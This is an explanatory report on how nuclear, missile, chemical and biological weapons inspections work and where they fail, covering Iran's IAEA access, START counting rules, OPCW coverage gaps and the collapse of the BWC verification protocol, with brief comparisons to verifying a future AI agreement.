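Inspectors can be very effective once they know where to look. North Korea declared some separated plutonium in its first report, and the IAEA's initial inspections showed that it had processed more than that. Syria claimed it had bought large amounts of barite, a heavy mineral, to shield hospital radiotherapy rooms, but the shipping documents listed a different purpose. Syria had also stopped the deliveries after Israel bombed the building that the IAEA later judged "very likely" to have been a secret reactor. In Iran, inspectors used the Additional Protocol to take samples at three suspect sites and found processed uranium at all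 of them, which Iran struggled to explain.

### Iran in late 2026

Iran later stopped applying the Protocol, and the IAEA has since lost most of its ordinary access as well. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites during a 12-day war. The IAEA calculated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60% before the strikes, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. That stockpile contained roughly 260 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

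The IAEA (2025) told its board that by November 2025 inspectors had returned to many of the sites that the attacks had not damaged. A second war began on 28 February 2026, with further strikes on nuclear facilities. In September 2026, inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant but had no access to other facilities. The same month, the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for non-compliance, for the first time in 20 years.

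The IAEA reported on 13 November 2026 that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material. This is a more basic failure than being unable to rule out secret sites, because inspectors had measured this uranium before the war. They usually check such material about once a month, but by the time of the report they had not verified it for 17 months.

The IAEA also cannot inspect a newer enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, the day the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency as saying it does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. Diplomats have said they believe the plant is in a tunnel network that was among the targets.

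Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, has refused to admit inspectors to the damaged nuclear sites until the war ends permanently and Iran's conditions are met (Asharq Al-Awsat, *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*). Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told the Security Council in October that access was "Iran's legal obligation" (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). At an IAEA board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026).

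Nothing in these reports suggests that the measurements failed. The IAEA knew how much uranium Iran had declared and reported openly when it no longer knew where that uranium was. But material accountancy works only while the host lets inspectors in. Inspections in Iran are now an extreme case of the trade-off between transparency and security, because a report that located the surviving uranium could also help Iran's enemies bomb it.

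Observation from outside can still provide some useful evidence about buildings. Grossi said in October that there was no sign of Iran trying to repair or rebuild the facilities damaged in the strikes. But such observation cannot show where a few hundred kilograms of uranium are.

### Counting missiles

Missiles are easier to account for than plutonium powder because they are separate items, and a correct count has no measurement error. The same is true of AI chips. It is harder to make sure that nobody has swapped, mislabelled or hidden a missile.

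The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, and the two countries destroyed more than 2,600 of them. START I, signed in 1991, and New START, signed in 2010, limited long-range missiles, bombers and the warheads assigned to them. Baker describes a similar system in all three treaties. Each side gave the other a list of its missiles, with their dimensions and locations, and updated the list when it moved or destroyed any. Each side also sent a limited number of inspection teams a year, between 10 and 28 depending on the treaty, mostly to count and measure missiles.

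Several rules made a false list of missiles harder to sustain. Under START, missiles had unique serial numbers. If inspectors found a number that was not on the list, or the same number at two bases, they had evidence of an undeclared missile. The treaty also required different types of missile to look different, and restricted where a side could keep them. Occasionally, a side had to display missiles in the open or slide back the roofs of their shelters so that satellites could photograph them.

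Factories needed closer monitoring because a country could hide a new missile before it reached a declared base. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk had assembled the SS-20, which the INF Treaty banned, and still made the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile whose first stage looked similar from outside. The United States therefore stationed up to 30 monitors at the factory gate around the clock, and Soviet monitors did the same at a plant in Magna, Utah.

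The monitors stayed outside the factory and watched its fence. Anything large enough to contain a banned missile had to leave through an exit that they controlled. They measured and weighed vehicles and containers, and X-rayed the contents where necessary. START continued this kind of monitoring, but New START dropped it because the American side had found it expensive and not very useful.

New START let inspectors check how many warheads a missile actually carried, whereas earlier rules had assigned a fixed number to each type of missile. Inspectors counted the objects on top of a selected missile while soft covers hid their design.

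These verification systems relied on satellites and spies to find secret missile bases, because inspectors visited only declared sites. They also contained escape clauses. START I let either side suspend almost all verification while it dispersed its nuclear forces in a crisis, because both governments cared more about protecting their own forces than about letting the other side count them.

New START's inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Its expiry ended the obligations of the United States and Russia to allow inspections, exchange data and not interfere with each other's satellites.

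### How often cheating went unnoticed

Baker reviewed the public record of nuclear verification systems up to early 2023, dividing them into three groups: safeguards against the spread of nuclear weapons, limits on American and Russian weapons, and test bans, which rely mostly on distant sensors. In each group, he found no known major failure of the strongest system that states had widely adopted. For safeguards, this is the comprehensive agreement combined with the Additional Protocol. For the American and Russian treaties, it is the system used under INF, START I and New START.

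Weaker verification systems did worse. The IAEA did not notice when Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities while they had only comprehensive safeguards agreements. It also missed weapons research in Yugoslavia and purchases for a weapons programme in South Korea. At declared facilities, Baker found no attempt to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material in about 50 years. Would-be cheaters may have avoided those facilities because they expected inspectors to catch them, although Iraq's abandoned plan suggests that the risk of being caught did not deter everyone.

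Seven states have pursued nuclear weapons while belonging to the NPT, and none is known to have acquired them as a member. Verification is only part of the reason. War ended Iraq's programme and an air strike destroyed Syria's reactor. Yugoslavia cancelled its programme, and North Korea left the treaty before it tested a weapon.

The one serious allegation of secret cheating under the three missile treaties is harder to classify. In 2014, the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that the INF Treaty banned. The accusation came about five years after the missile's development began, but apparently two years before Russia finished testing it. By 2019, Russia had reportedly deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles, less than a fifteenth of the number of intermediate-range missiles that the Soviet Union had before the treaty.

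Baker tentatively concludes that American monitoring was adequate. That seems right by the older standard of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to respond, although Russia did not return to compliance after it was accused, and the United States left the INF Treaty in 2019. We can learn little from this case about inspections, because those under the treaty had ended in 2001 and the evidence came from national intelligence.

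Baker acknowledges that his review would not include violations that states had kept completely secret. He thinks there are probably few such cases, because governments usually want others to know that they have nuclear weapons, and new leaders sometimes reveal what their predecessors hid. Governments also have reasons to spread false information about their own and their rivals' programmes.

The strongest verification systems have also rarely been tested. Iran is the only known case of a state pursuing a weapons programme while it applied the Additional Protocol, and Baker could not establish how long Iran's undeclared work went on before the IAEA discovered it. States choose whether to accept the Protocol, so those with something to hide can decline it. Even if a system had detected three serious violations out of three, that would be weak evidence of its reliability, because a system that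 misses half of all violations would still catch three in a row one time in eight.

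## How are chemical weapons inspections carried out, and what do they miss?

Nuclear inspectors track a few rare materials, but the ingredients of chemical weapons are often ordinary industrial goods. Phosgene caused most of the gas deaths of the First World War, and chemical companies now use it to make plastics. Thiodiglycol is used in inks and can be turned into mustard gas in one reaction. Banning every such substance would shut down much of the chemical industry, so the Chemical Weapons Convention bans them only when they are intended for use as weapons.

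### A ban by purpose, supported by lists

Under the Convention, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds it in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. The same rule covers precursors, the chemicals that react to form toxic chemicals. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical attack and law enforcement. Because the rule names no substances, it also applies to chemicals not yet invented.

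Because inspectors can't observe intentions, the Convention adds three lists of chemicals, called schedules, that determine what companies must report and which plants inspectors may visit.

Schedule 1 contains chemicals that have been used as weapons, or easily could be, and have little peaceful use, such as sarin, VX, mustard gas and ricin. A state may hold no more than one tonne of them in total, for purposes such as medical research and testing gas masks. Schedule 2 contains chemicals that pose a significant risk but that industry uses in modest amounts, including thiodiglycol. A plant must declare them once it handles more than 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical, and inspections start at ten times those amounts. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene. A plant must declare them above 30 tonnes a year and can be inspected above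 200 tonnes.

These lists alone would not cover a pesticide plant that could later make nerve agent with much the same equipment. The Convention therefore also covers "other chemical production facilities", which are sites that make more than 200 tonnes a year of unlisted organic chemicals, or more than 30 tonnes a year of one that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. These elements are common in nerve agents and mustard gas. Plants that make only hydrocarbons or explosives are exempt.

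The Convention restricts some chemicals that its inspectors don't regularly check. Police may hold tear gas, for example, but armies may not use it as a method of warfare. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the inspections, has found the tear gas CS in samples that Ukraine collected at the front. Members must declare which riot control agents, such as tear gas, they hold, but they don't have to accept regular inspections of them. OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025) acknowledges that the organisation therefore cannot verify that members use these chemicals only for permitted purposes.

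### A routine inspection

The OPCW chooses which plants to inspect, and it selects Schedule 3 and other chemical plants partly at random. It gives the host government at least 48 hours' notice for a Schedule 2 plant and at least 120 hours' notice for a Schedule 3 or other plant.

Each member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has a national authority, a government office that collects companies' declarations and escorts inspectors. The UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* describes an office that contacts about 350 organisations a year, backed by a law that obliges companies and universities to admit inspectors. Many governments lack such powers. By November 2025, 131 members had comprehensive legislation implementing the Convention, and 62 had only part of it or none.

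The plant's operator first briefs the inspectors on safety and on what the site makes. The inspectors then tour the production area, storage tanks and waste treatment, and check whether the equipment matches the declaration. They compare production logs with purchases and shipments, and talk to staff. Their main task at most plants is to confirm that the declaration is right and that nobody is making Schedule 1 chemicals. An inspection may last up to 96 hours at a Schedule 2 plant but normally 24 hours at a Schedule 3 or other plant.

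Inspectors may also ask for samples, which plant staff usually take while the inspectors watch. If possible, the team analyses them on site with portable equipment. A full analysis could reveal a company's recipe, so the software can run in a "blinded" mode that reports only matches with an agreed list of chemicals. If a sample has to leave the site, OPCW-approved laboratories analyse it independently of one another.

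The blinded software is one form of managed access, which also lets a host put away documents, cover control panels, log out of computers or have inspectors pick a few rooms at random instead of opening them all. As under the Additional Protocol, a host that closes off an area must try to answer the inspectors' question another way. For example, a company that won't show the inside of a reactor because the catalyst is secret might offer purchase records and a sample from the outlet pipe.

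Before leaving, the inspectors go through their preliminary findings with the host. They then write a confidential report, to which the government can attach comments.

### How much the inspections cover

At the end of 2024, members had declared 5,502 industrial sites, of which 5,072 were above the thresholds for inspection, according to the OPCW's annual report (2025). The last column below shows the number of inspectable sites divided by the number of inspections that year.

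| Type of site | Declared | Inspectable | Inspected in 2024 | Average interval at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 28 | 11 | 2.5 years |
| Schedule 2 | 457 | 229 | 42 | 5.5 years |
| Schedule 3 | 400 | 374 | 10 | 37 years |
| Other chemical production | 4,617 | 4,441 | 137 | 32 years |
| Total | 5,502 | 5,072 | 200 | 25 years |

Inspections concentrate on the sites with the most dangerous chemicals, which leaves few for the other chemical plants that a cheating government might convert. A government that misused one of these other plants would face about a 3% chance of an inspection there in any one year, and about 14% over five years. If the plant were selected, the government would have five days to clean it up before inspectors arrived.

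The OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year until 2019. The number fell to 82 in 2020, during the pandemic, and had recovered to 200 by 2024. OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) reports 200 again for 2025, with 210 planned for 2026 and 241 for 2027. It also warns that travel costs and worsening security may put the 2026 plan out of reach.

In 2024, inspectors recommended fuller declarations after 108 of the 200 inspections and found issues that needed further attention in 11. Three of the plants turned out not to be inspectable because of errors in their declarations. Inspectors took samples in only six inspections. These results show that inspections improve declarations, but they provide little evidence about whether inspectors would recognise a well-disguised weapons plant, since no routine industry inspection is publicly known to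 have uncovered one.

Chemical declarations are also much looser than nuclear accounts. For 2023, members declared 807 transfers of Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals large enough that both countries had to report them. In 567 of these, the two reports did not match. Many of the differences are probably clerical, but the Convention has no equivalent of the nuclear material balance to help inspectors tell an error from a diversion. World trade in Schedule 3 chemicals alone was about 569,000 tonnes that year, and a few tonnes of nerve agent would be a serious weapon.

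### Challenge inspections

Any member can request a challenge inspection at any place on another member's territory, declared or not, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council, made up of 41 member states, can stop a request only by a three-quarters majority (NTI, *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*), and must do so within 12 hours.

The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the country, and it can negotiate over the site's boundaries and how much access inspectors get. It must let them into the site within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. Until then, they can watch the exits and check vehicles that leave. Four and a half days might be enough to remove documents or a few drums of chemicals, but removing every trace of nerve agent from pipes and concrete is harder.

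No member is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection since the Convention took effect in 1997. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations in the early years but never requested a challenge inspection. In April 2018, a helicopter dropped a gas cylinder on a residential building in Douma, Syria, and about 43 people died. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) examined that option after the attack and called it "uncharted territory". The Arms Control Association (2021) urged members to set a precedent by requesting one.

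Specialists usually attribute this reluctance to the risks for the requesting state. That state has to say where to look, which may expose an intelligence source. If inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim innocence, even if it has only moved the evidence. It may also retaliate with a request of its own. And because no state has ever made a request, the first one would look like an extraordinary accusation.

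Governments also have gentler options, such as the Convention's clarification procedure. In 2025, Benin, Chad and Mauritania used it to question Sudan about alleged chemical attacks in its civil war, and the countries have since exchanged letters under the Executive Council's supervision. The OPCW has no authority to step in on its own initiative.

The threat of a challenge inspection may still deter some cheating, but it is impossible to tell from the record of these inspections. Letting the inspectorate start them itself would avoid some of the diplomatic friction, but governments might be less willing to accept an inspectorate with that power.

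### Declared and hidden weapons

The Convention has succeeded most clearly with weapons that states declared. Eight states declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, and the OPCW verified that they destroyed all of it. The United States finished last, in July 2023. Another commonly cited figure, 70,494 tonnes, is lower because it counts only Category 1 weapons, those based on Schedule 1 chemicals. Fourteen states also declared 97 production facilities, of which they destroyed 74 and converted 23 to peaceful use.

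Verifying the destruction of declared chemical weapons was slow and expensive but conceptually simple, because the owner had told inspectors what it had and where. Inspectors counted the munitions, sampled their contents and watched them go through the destruction plant. They had no such information to start from when a state left weapons off its declaration.

Syria joined the Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus killed more than 1,400 people and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, according to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*, and these left the country in 2014 for destruction. The UN Security Council had demanded unrestricted access for inspectors, which went beyond the Convention's ordinary rules.

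OPCW experts soon found gaps in Syria's declaration. Under their questioning, Syria amended it 20 times, adding a production facility, four research facilities and work on six more chemical warfare agents. The experts raised 26 issues but had resolved only seven by the time Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. In one case, inspectors detected an undeclared Schedule 2 chemical at a research centre in 2018 and still had no satisfactory explanation six years later.

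Chemical attacks continued during these talks. Some used chlorine, which is not on any of the schedules because it is so common in industry. For example, OPCW investigators concluded that a Syrian military helicopter dropped at least one pressurised cylinder of chlorine on Kafr Zeita in October 2016, injuring 35 people. Assad's government never let these investigators into the country.

For a decade, the OPCW correctly judged that Syria's declaration was false, but it could not find what was missing. Assad had declared 26 locations. Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026) reports that the organisation now suspects more than 100 others were involved.

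Since 2025, Syria's new government has opened sites, handed over documents and let inspectors interview scientists from the old programme, but evidence can still disappear. In August 2025, some of those scientists told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. Inspectors waited until the authorities could guarantee their safety, and when they arrived in January 2026 the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said someone had taken them to a scrapyard a month earlier.

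In May 2026, inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Syria added them and other items to its declaration in June, and in August it destroyed 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). The 42 bombs were empty casings. When the Executive Council restored Syria's voting rights in July, 19 of the 26 issues were still open. In November, the OPCW's head told members that inspectors had found what was probably equipment for producing or using chemical weapons early that month (Asharq Al-Awsat).

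Syria was an unusually hard case because it was at war for most of this period. But the most productive discoveries came after a change of government, which inspection procedures cannot bring about. Inspectors of any dual-use industry would likewise find it harder to discover unlisted items than to check listed ones.

### Novichok and the limits of a list

Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile, the world's largest, in September 2017. The following March, someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok, a type of nerve agent that Soviet chemists had developed in secret. A local woman, Dawn Sturgess, later died after handling a discarded perfume bottle that contained the poison. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility.

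Novichoks were not on the schedules at the time of the attack. The attack was still illegal, because the ban depends on a chemical's purpose, but no company or laboratory had to declare the agents by name, and routine inspectors had no listed entry to check for. Scientists and governments had known about Novichoks since the early 1990s, when the Soviet chemist Vil Mirzayanov made the programme public. Governments hesitated to list them, probably in part because other would-be poisoners could learn from the list which chemical structures work.

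In November 2019, members agreed to add the Novichok families and another group of nerve agents to Schedule 1. The change took effect in June 2020. Two months later, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent that closely resembled the new entries but, according to the OPCW, was not on the list.

Navalny died in prison in 2024. In February 2026, five European governments announced that their analyses showed he had been killed with epibatidine, a toxin that comes from a South American frog and that laboratories have been able to make since the 1990s. Epibatidine is also not listed in the Convention's schedules. The OPCW replied that any use of a toxic chemical to kill falls under the Convention, whether the chemical comes from an animal or a laboratory.

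A complete list would probably not have prevented these poisonings, because each needed only a tiny amount and industry inspections look for production on a far larger scale. The gap in the list matters more when a state wants an unlisted agent for its army. The state would have to make tonnes of it, but inspectors might analyse a sample in blinded mode and see no match.

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention first changed its schedules of controlled chemicals 22 years after the treaty took effect. An AI agreement that named particular chips would need amending far sooner, because chip designers release a new generation about every two years.

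## Why does the Biological Weapons Convention have no inspections?

A state that wants a chemical arsenal has to make tonnes of agent, so the Chemical Weapons Convention can set many of its thresholds by weight. Weight is a much less useful measure for biological weapons, because bacteria and viruses multiply. This makes biological weapons harder to inspect for, but it only partly explains why the BWC has no inspections. The governments that wrote the treaty did not insist on them, and a later attempt to add them collapsed in 2001.

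### Weapons that grow

Many bacteria can double in number in under an hour if they have enough food and warmth. Growing one gram into one tonne takes about 20 doublings, since 2^20 is roughly a million. Real production is slower, because staff have to move the culture through larger and larger vessels and keep other microbes out, but it still takes only days or weeks. A state may need years to build an enrichment plant and stockpile enriched uranium.

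Material accountancy does not work well for organisms that can be regrown. Inspectors at a plutonium store can ask where a missing 8 kg went. A weapons programme might need only one vial from a vaccine plant, and the owner can grow a replacement so that the stock looks complete. In this respect a culture is more like a computer file than like plutonium. Toxins, which the BWC also bans, do not reproduce, but many come from organisms that do.

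The equipment is ordinary as well. Companies grow microbes in closed tanks called fermenters, and *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that the same tank can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. In 1999 and 2000, a US defence agency tested how visible a small weapons plant would be. Its staff bought commercial equipment, assembled it in Nevada and grew a harmless relative of the anthrax bacterium. The purchases reportedly raised no alarm.

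A state also does not need a stockpile, which is often the easiest thing for an inspector to recognise. Many biological agents lose their strength in storage, so a government may prefer to keep frozen seed cultures and an idle factory, and start production only when war looks likely.

Defensive research makes the problem worse. To test a vaccine against inhaled anthrax, scientists grow dangerous anthrax bacteria and expose animals to a fine mist of them. Someone developing a weapon would run much the same experiment. The BWC bans this work only when its purpose is to develop a weapon. The Indian defence research institute IDSA (2023) notes that defining the ban by purpose has kept it up to date as science has changed, but the BWC lacks the lists and thresholds that guide chemical inspectors.

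The Nevada project shows how hard it is to judge intent from outside. Journalists revealed it in September 2001, along with a CIA project to build and test a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet. American officials said both were defensive because they helped the United States understand what an enemy could do. Some arms control lawyers thought the bomblet was illegal, because the BWC bans weapons designed to deliver germs regardless of how their owner plans to use them. If another country had built the same two things in secret, American officials would probably have called them a weapons programme.

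### A treaty without inspectors

In the late 1960s, talks on banning chemical and biological weapons together were stuck, partly over how to verify a chemical ban. Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons first. Its 1969 draft treaty had no routine inspections but would have let the UN Secretary-General investigate alleged biological attacks. That November, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons whatever other countries did.

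After Nixon's decision, the United States had less at stake in the treaty. American officials thought that biological weapons were of little military use to a country with nuclear weapons, and a treaty would bind others to a restriction that the United States had already accepted. The Soviet Union opposed international inspectors on its territory. When the two governments agreed on a text in 1971, they left out the British investigation procedure.

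Without inspections, member states can only consult a suspected violator or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. No state complained to the Council until 2022, when Russia asked it to investigate American-supported laboratories in Ukraine, and only Russia and China voted in favour.

The Soviet Union expanded its weapons programme at about the time the treaty took effect. In the early 1970s, it created Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories whose work on drugs and vaccines provided cover for weapons research. Biopreparat and the military laboratories together employed tens of thousands of people. A plant at Stepnogorsk, in what is now Kazakhstan, could have produced hundreds of tonnes of anthrax agent in wartime but stood mostly idle in peacetime, so a search for a large stockpile there would have found little.

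In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American intelligence suspected an accident at a weapons site, while Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had advised the US government to give up biological weapons, at first found the Soviet explanation plausible. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. Meselson then led a team that mapped where the victims had been on a single day and found that nearly all of them had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

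Outsiders learned the scale of the programme from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989, and Ken Alibek, the organisation's deputy head, left for the United States in 1992. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) counts this as a failure of the BWC to detect a violation, and links it to the treaty's reliance on states' reports about themselves. But the BWC was not set up to detect violations, so the case does not show whether inspectors would have done better. Two experiments in the 1990s provide more direct evidence.

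### Inspections in Russia and Iraq

After Pasechnik's defection, the United States and Britain privately pressed Moscow to open its sites. Their specialists visited four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991. They saw chambers where staff could test how germs spread through the air, and their hosts described the work as defensive. A Soviet team visited four American sites that December. Alibek, a member of the team, later wrote that he had found no weapons programme but that officials in Moscow wanted a report saying the opposite.

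In September 1992, Russia acknowledged the Soviet biological weapons programme, said it had ended, and agreed with the United States and Britain on further visits. The visits would start at non-military sites and extend to military ones once the three governments had agreed on rules. Visits to non-military sites in all three countries took place in 1993 and 1994. The governments never agreed on rules for military laboratories, so the Russian ones that most worried the United States and Britain stayed closed, and the talks lapsed in the mid-1990s.

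Because the visits were reciprocal, Russia could answer every awkward question about its own sites with one about an American or British company. The three governments had no neutral body to weigh the findings, so each could interpret ambiguous equipment as it liked. The Western governments also wanted to avoid weakening Mikhail Gorbachev and then Boris Yeltsin, which limited how hard they were willing to push in public. None of these problems is specific to biology. The visitors in 1991 recognised suspicious equipment but could not make their hosts explain it honestly.

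In 1991, after the Gulf War, the Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to disarm Iraq and gave its inspectors access that no BWC member had accepted. Iraq at first denied having any biological weapons programme, then admitted only to a little defensive research. UNSCOM inspectors visited a plant called al-Hakam that year. Iraq said the plant made animal feed, and the inspectors could not prove otherwise, although it had produced anthrax and botulinum toxin.

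UNSCOM made its breakthrough with a method close to material accountancy. It learned from foreign suppliers that in 1988 Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient mixture that laboratories feed to bacteria. Iraqi hospitals used less than 200 kg a year. Inspectors could find only about 22 tonnes, and Iraq had no credible explanation for the rest. On 1 July 1995, Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents.

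Iraq still denied having put biological agents into weapons. In August 1995, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had overseen Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then disclosed that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with anthrax and toxins. UNSCOM supervised the demolition of the al-Hakam plant in 1996.

Iraq said it had secretly destroyed its biological weapons in 1991, but it had kept few records, and inspectors could never confirm how much it had destroyed. American investigators who searched the country after the 2003 invasion found no stockpile.

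UNSCOM therefore exposed a large biological programme before any defector did, but it took four years in a defeated country under sanctions. The method also depended on Iraq having bought its growth medium abroad, in bulk, with almost no civilian industry to explain the purchase. A country with a large pharmaceutical sector legitimately uses far more medium, and 17 tonnes could go unnoticed in its accounts.

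### The expert study and the protocol

While UNSCOM was working in Iraq, BWC members asked whether inspections could work more generally. A 1991 conference set up a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to examine the question from a scientific and technical standpoint. The group met four times in 1992 and 1993, and its *Report* (1993) identified 21 potential measures. These ranged from reading scientific publications and studying satellite images to interviewing staff, auditing records and taking samples.

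The experts assessed each measure against six criteria and, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 1993), also examined some combinations of measures. They concluded that no single measure could reliably separate prohibited from permitted work, but that several together could increase confidence that members were complying. This conclusion implies that inspections would provide useful evidence, but it doesn't include an estimate of how often they would catch a cheater.

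A special conference in 1994 found the study a good basis for strengthening the treaty, but noted that the experts had left some questions open, including which agents to cover and in what quantities (BWC Special Conference, 1994). An inspector would need those answers to judge whether a freezer or a fermenter was suspicious.

The conference created the Ad Hoc Group, which began negotiating a legally binding protocol to the treaty in 1995. The group's instructions, quoted in Dando and Whitby (2024), were that the measures should be reliable and cover all relevant facilities and activities, but also be cheap and "as non-intrusive as possible". *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention*, a paper on the group's future, describes a draft that by 2001 combined declarations, on-site visits and challenge investigations. This design was similar to that of the chemical convention.

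On 25 July 2001, two days into what was supposed to be the last session, the American ambassador Donald Mahley rejected the draft protocol. *United States Rejects Protocol* (Rissanen 2001) calls this a "double rejection" because Mahley also refused to negotiate further along the same lines. The Arms Control Association quotes him saying that the United States could not support the text "even with changes".

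Mahley objected mainly that the protocol would not improve the ability to verify compliance and that it would put national security and confidential business information at risk, according to USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), a US government release. A senior official told reporters in Washington the same day that the draft "added nothing to our verification capabilities" (USINFO (2001)).

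Under an inspection system, most declared sites would be legitimate companies and defence laboratories in open countries, while a cheater would work at an undeclared site. Inspections would therefore expose honest members' secrets without finding much. Sampling is also unusually risky for biological companies because, while a chemical sample may reveal a recipe, a biological sample can contain the living production strain, which a competitor could grow.

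American opposition ended the talks, but the negotiating states were already divided and might not have reached an agreement anyway. Daley lists disputes over commercial secrecy, biodefence and export controls. Some developing countries wanted to loosen the controls that richer states place on sales of biological equipment, and the richer states refused.

### Unverifiable, or only unverified?

People who know this history disagree about whether a ban on biological weapons can be verified. Jean Pascal Zanders framed the choice in the title of a chapter, "Seeking the impossible or impossible to seek?" (in Lindstrom, Zanders and Nixdorff, 2006). Mahley told the Ad Hoc Group that the traditional approach to verification was "not a workable structure for biological weapons", which implies that a better draft along the same lines would have failed too. Others say the treaty is unverified only because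 governments have never tried to verify it. Malcolm Dando and Simon Whitby, British academics, have long argued for stronger measures, and *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* urged the Ad Hoc Group to continue after the American withdrawal.

The best evidence for Mahley's view is that inspections failed even at the right sites. UNSCOM visited al-Hakam in 1991 and left without proof, and American and British specialists toured Soviet weapons institutes but could not refute their hosts' explanations. A small programme would be even harder to find, because it might need only a few scientists and a room in a university, and inspectors could not visit every such room in a country.

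Iraq's growth medium is the best evidence that biological inspections can detect cheating. A programme big enough to arm missiles has to buy supplies, build plants and test weapons, and inspectors who can compare suppliers' records with what they find on site have a reasonable chance of catching inconsistencies. Britain and some other countries also ran practice inspections at their own biological sites in the 1990s and reported that managed access could protect commercial secrets. However, the hosts had no weapons programmes to hide, so these exercises are better evidence of the burden inspections impose than of their ability to detect cheating.

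The chemical convention, which does have inspections, is a further reason to doubt that physical obstacles alone explain their absence from the biological one, since Vaynman and Volpe rate chemical technology and biotechnology alike. Chemical weapons are easier to find because they must be produced in bulk, but the politics also differed. The American chemical industry helped design the chemical inspections and supported them, while American pharmaceutical companies opposed routine visits to their plants.

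The disagreement is partly about what verification has to achieve. In Lele, Littlewood and colleagues (2024), four experts from India, Canada, Russia and the United States answered the same questions about BWC verification and gave different accounts of what it is. One of them, Anastasia Malygina, distinguishes verification from measures that only increase transparency. The record suggests that inspections could do a great deal to make a Soviet-sized programme difficult to hide. But Mahley was right that no set of inspections yet proposed would rule out a programme that fits in one laboratory. Ruling out small programmes matters more here than in nuclear arms control, because a small amount of a contagious agent could cause enormous harm.

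### Returns that nobody checks

Instead of inspections, BWC members exchange annual reports called confidence-building measures. *BWC confidence building measures*, a study of the system, traces them to a 1986 conference where states sought to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". States report their high-security laboratories, biodefence programmes, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks of disease.

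According to CBW Events (2025), which publishes daily reports from the convention's meetings, members filed 106 returns in 2023, 113 in 2024 and 117 in 2025 as of December. The 2025 total was the sixth annual record in a row and represented about 62% of the treaty's 189 members. Nobody is responsible for checking whether returns are true, and the Soviet Union took part in the late 1980s without mentioning its weapons programme. The returns may reassure neighbours who already trust each other, and they give intelligence agencies claims to test, but a reader cannot distinguish a well-written false return from an honest one.

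### Back to verification since 2022

For two decades after 2001, the members avoided negotiating on verification. In 2022, they set up a working group on strengthening the treaty and gave it seven topics, one of which was compliance and verification. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) quotes the mandate, which allowed for "possible legally-binding measures".

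The group works by consensus, so any member can block it. Its December 2025 session ended without a final report. Delegates had just reached page 21 of a 29-page draft when time ran out (CBW Events, 2025). The following week, the annual meeting of members adopted an agenda but could not agree on a programme of work (BWC Meeting of States Parties, 2025).

The working group met again in February and August 2026. In February, delegates clearly agreed that the review conference due in 2027 should create a new group on compliance and verification (CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026)). By the end of August, they had agreed at least informally on 93.5% of the draft report (CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026)). The agreement is provisional because any member can withdraw its consent to a paragraph if the whole report fails. In August, some delegations refused to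 confirm language they had accepted in informal talks.

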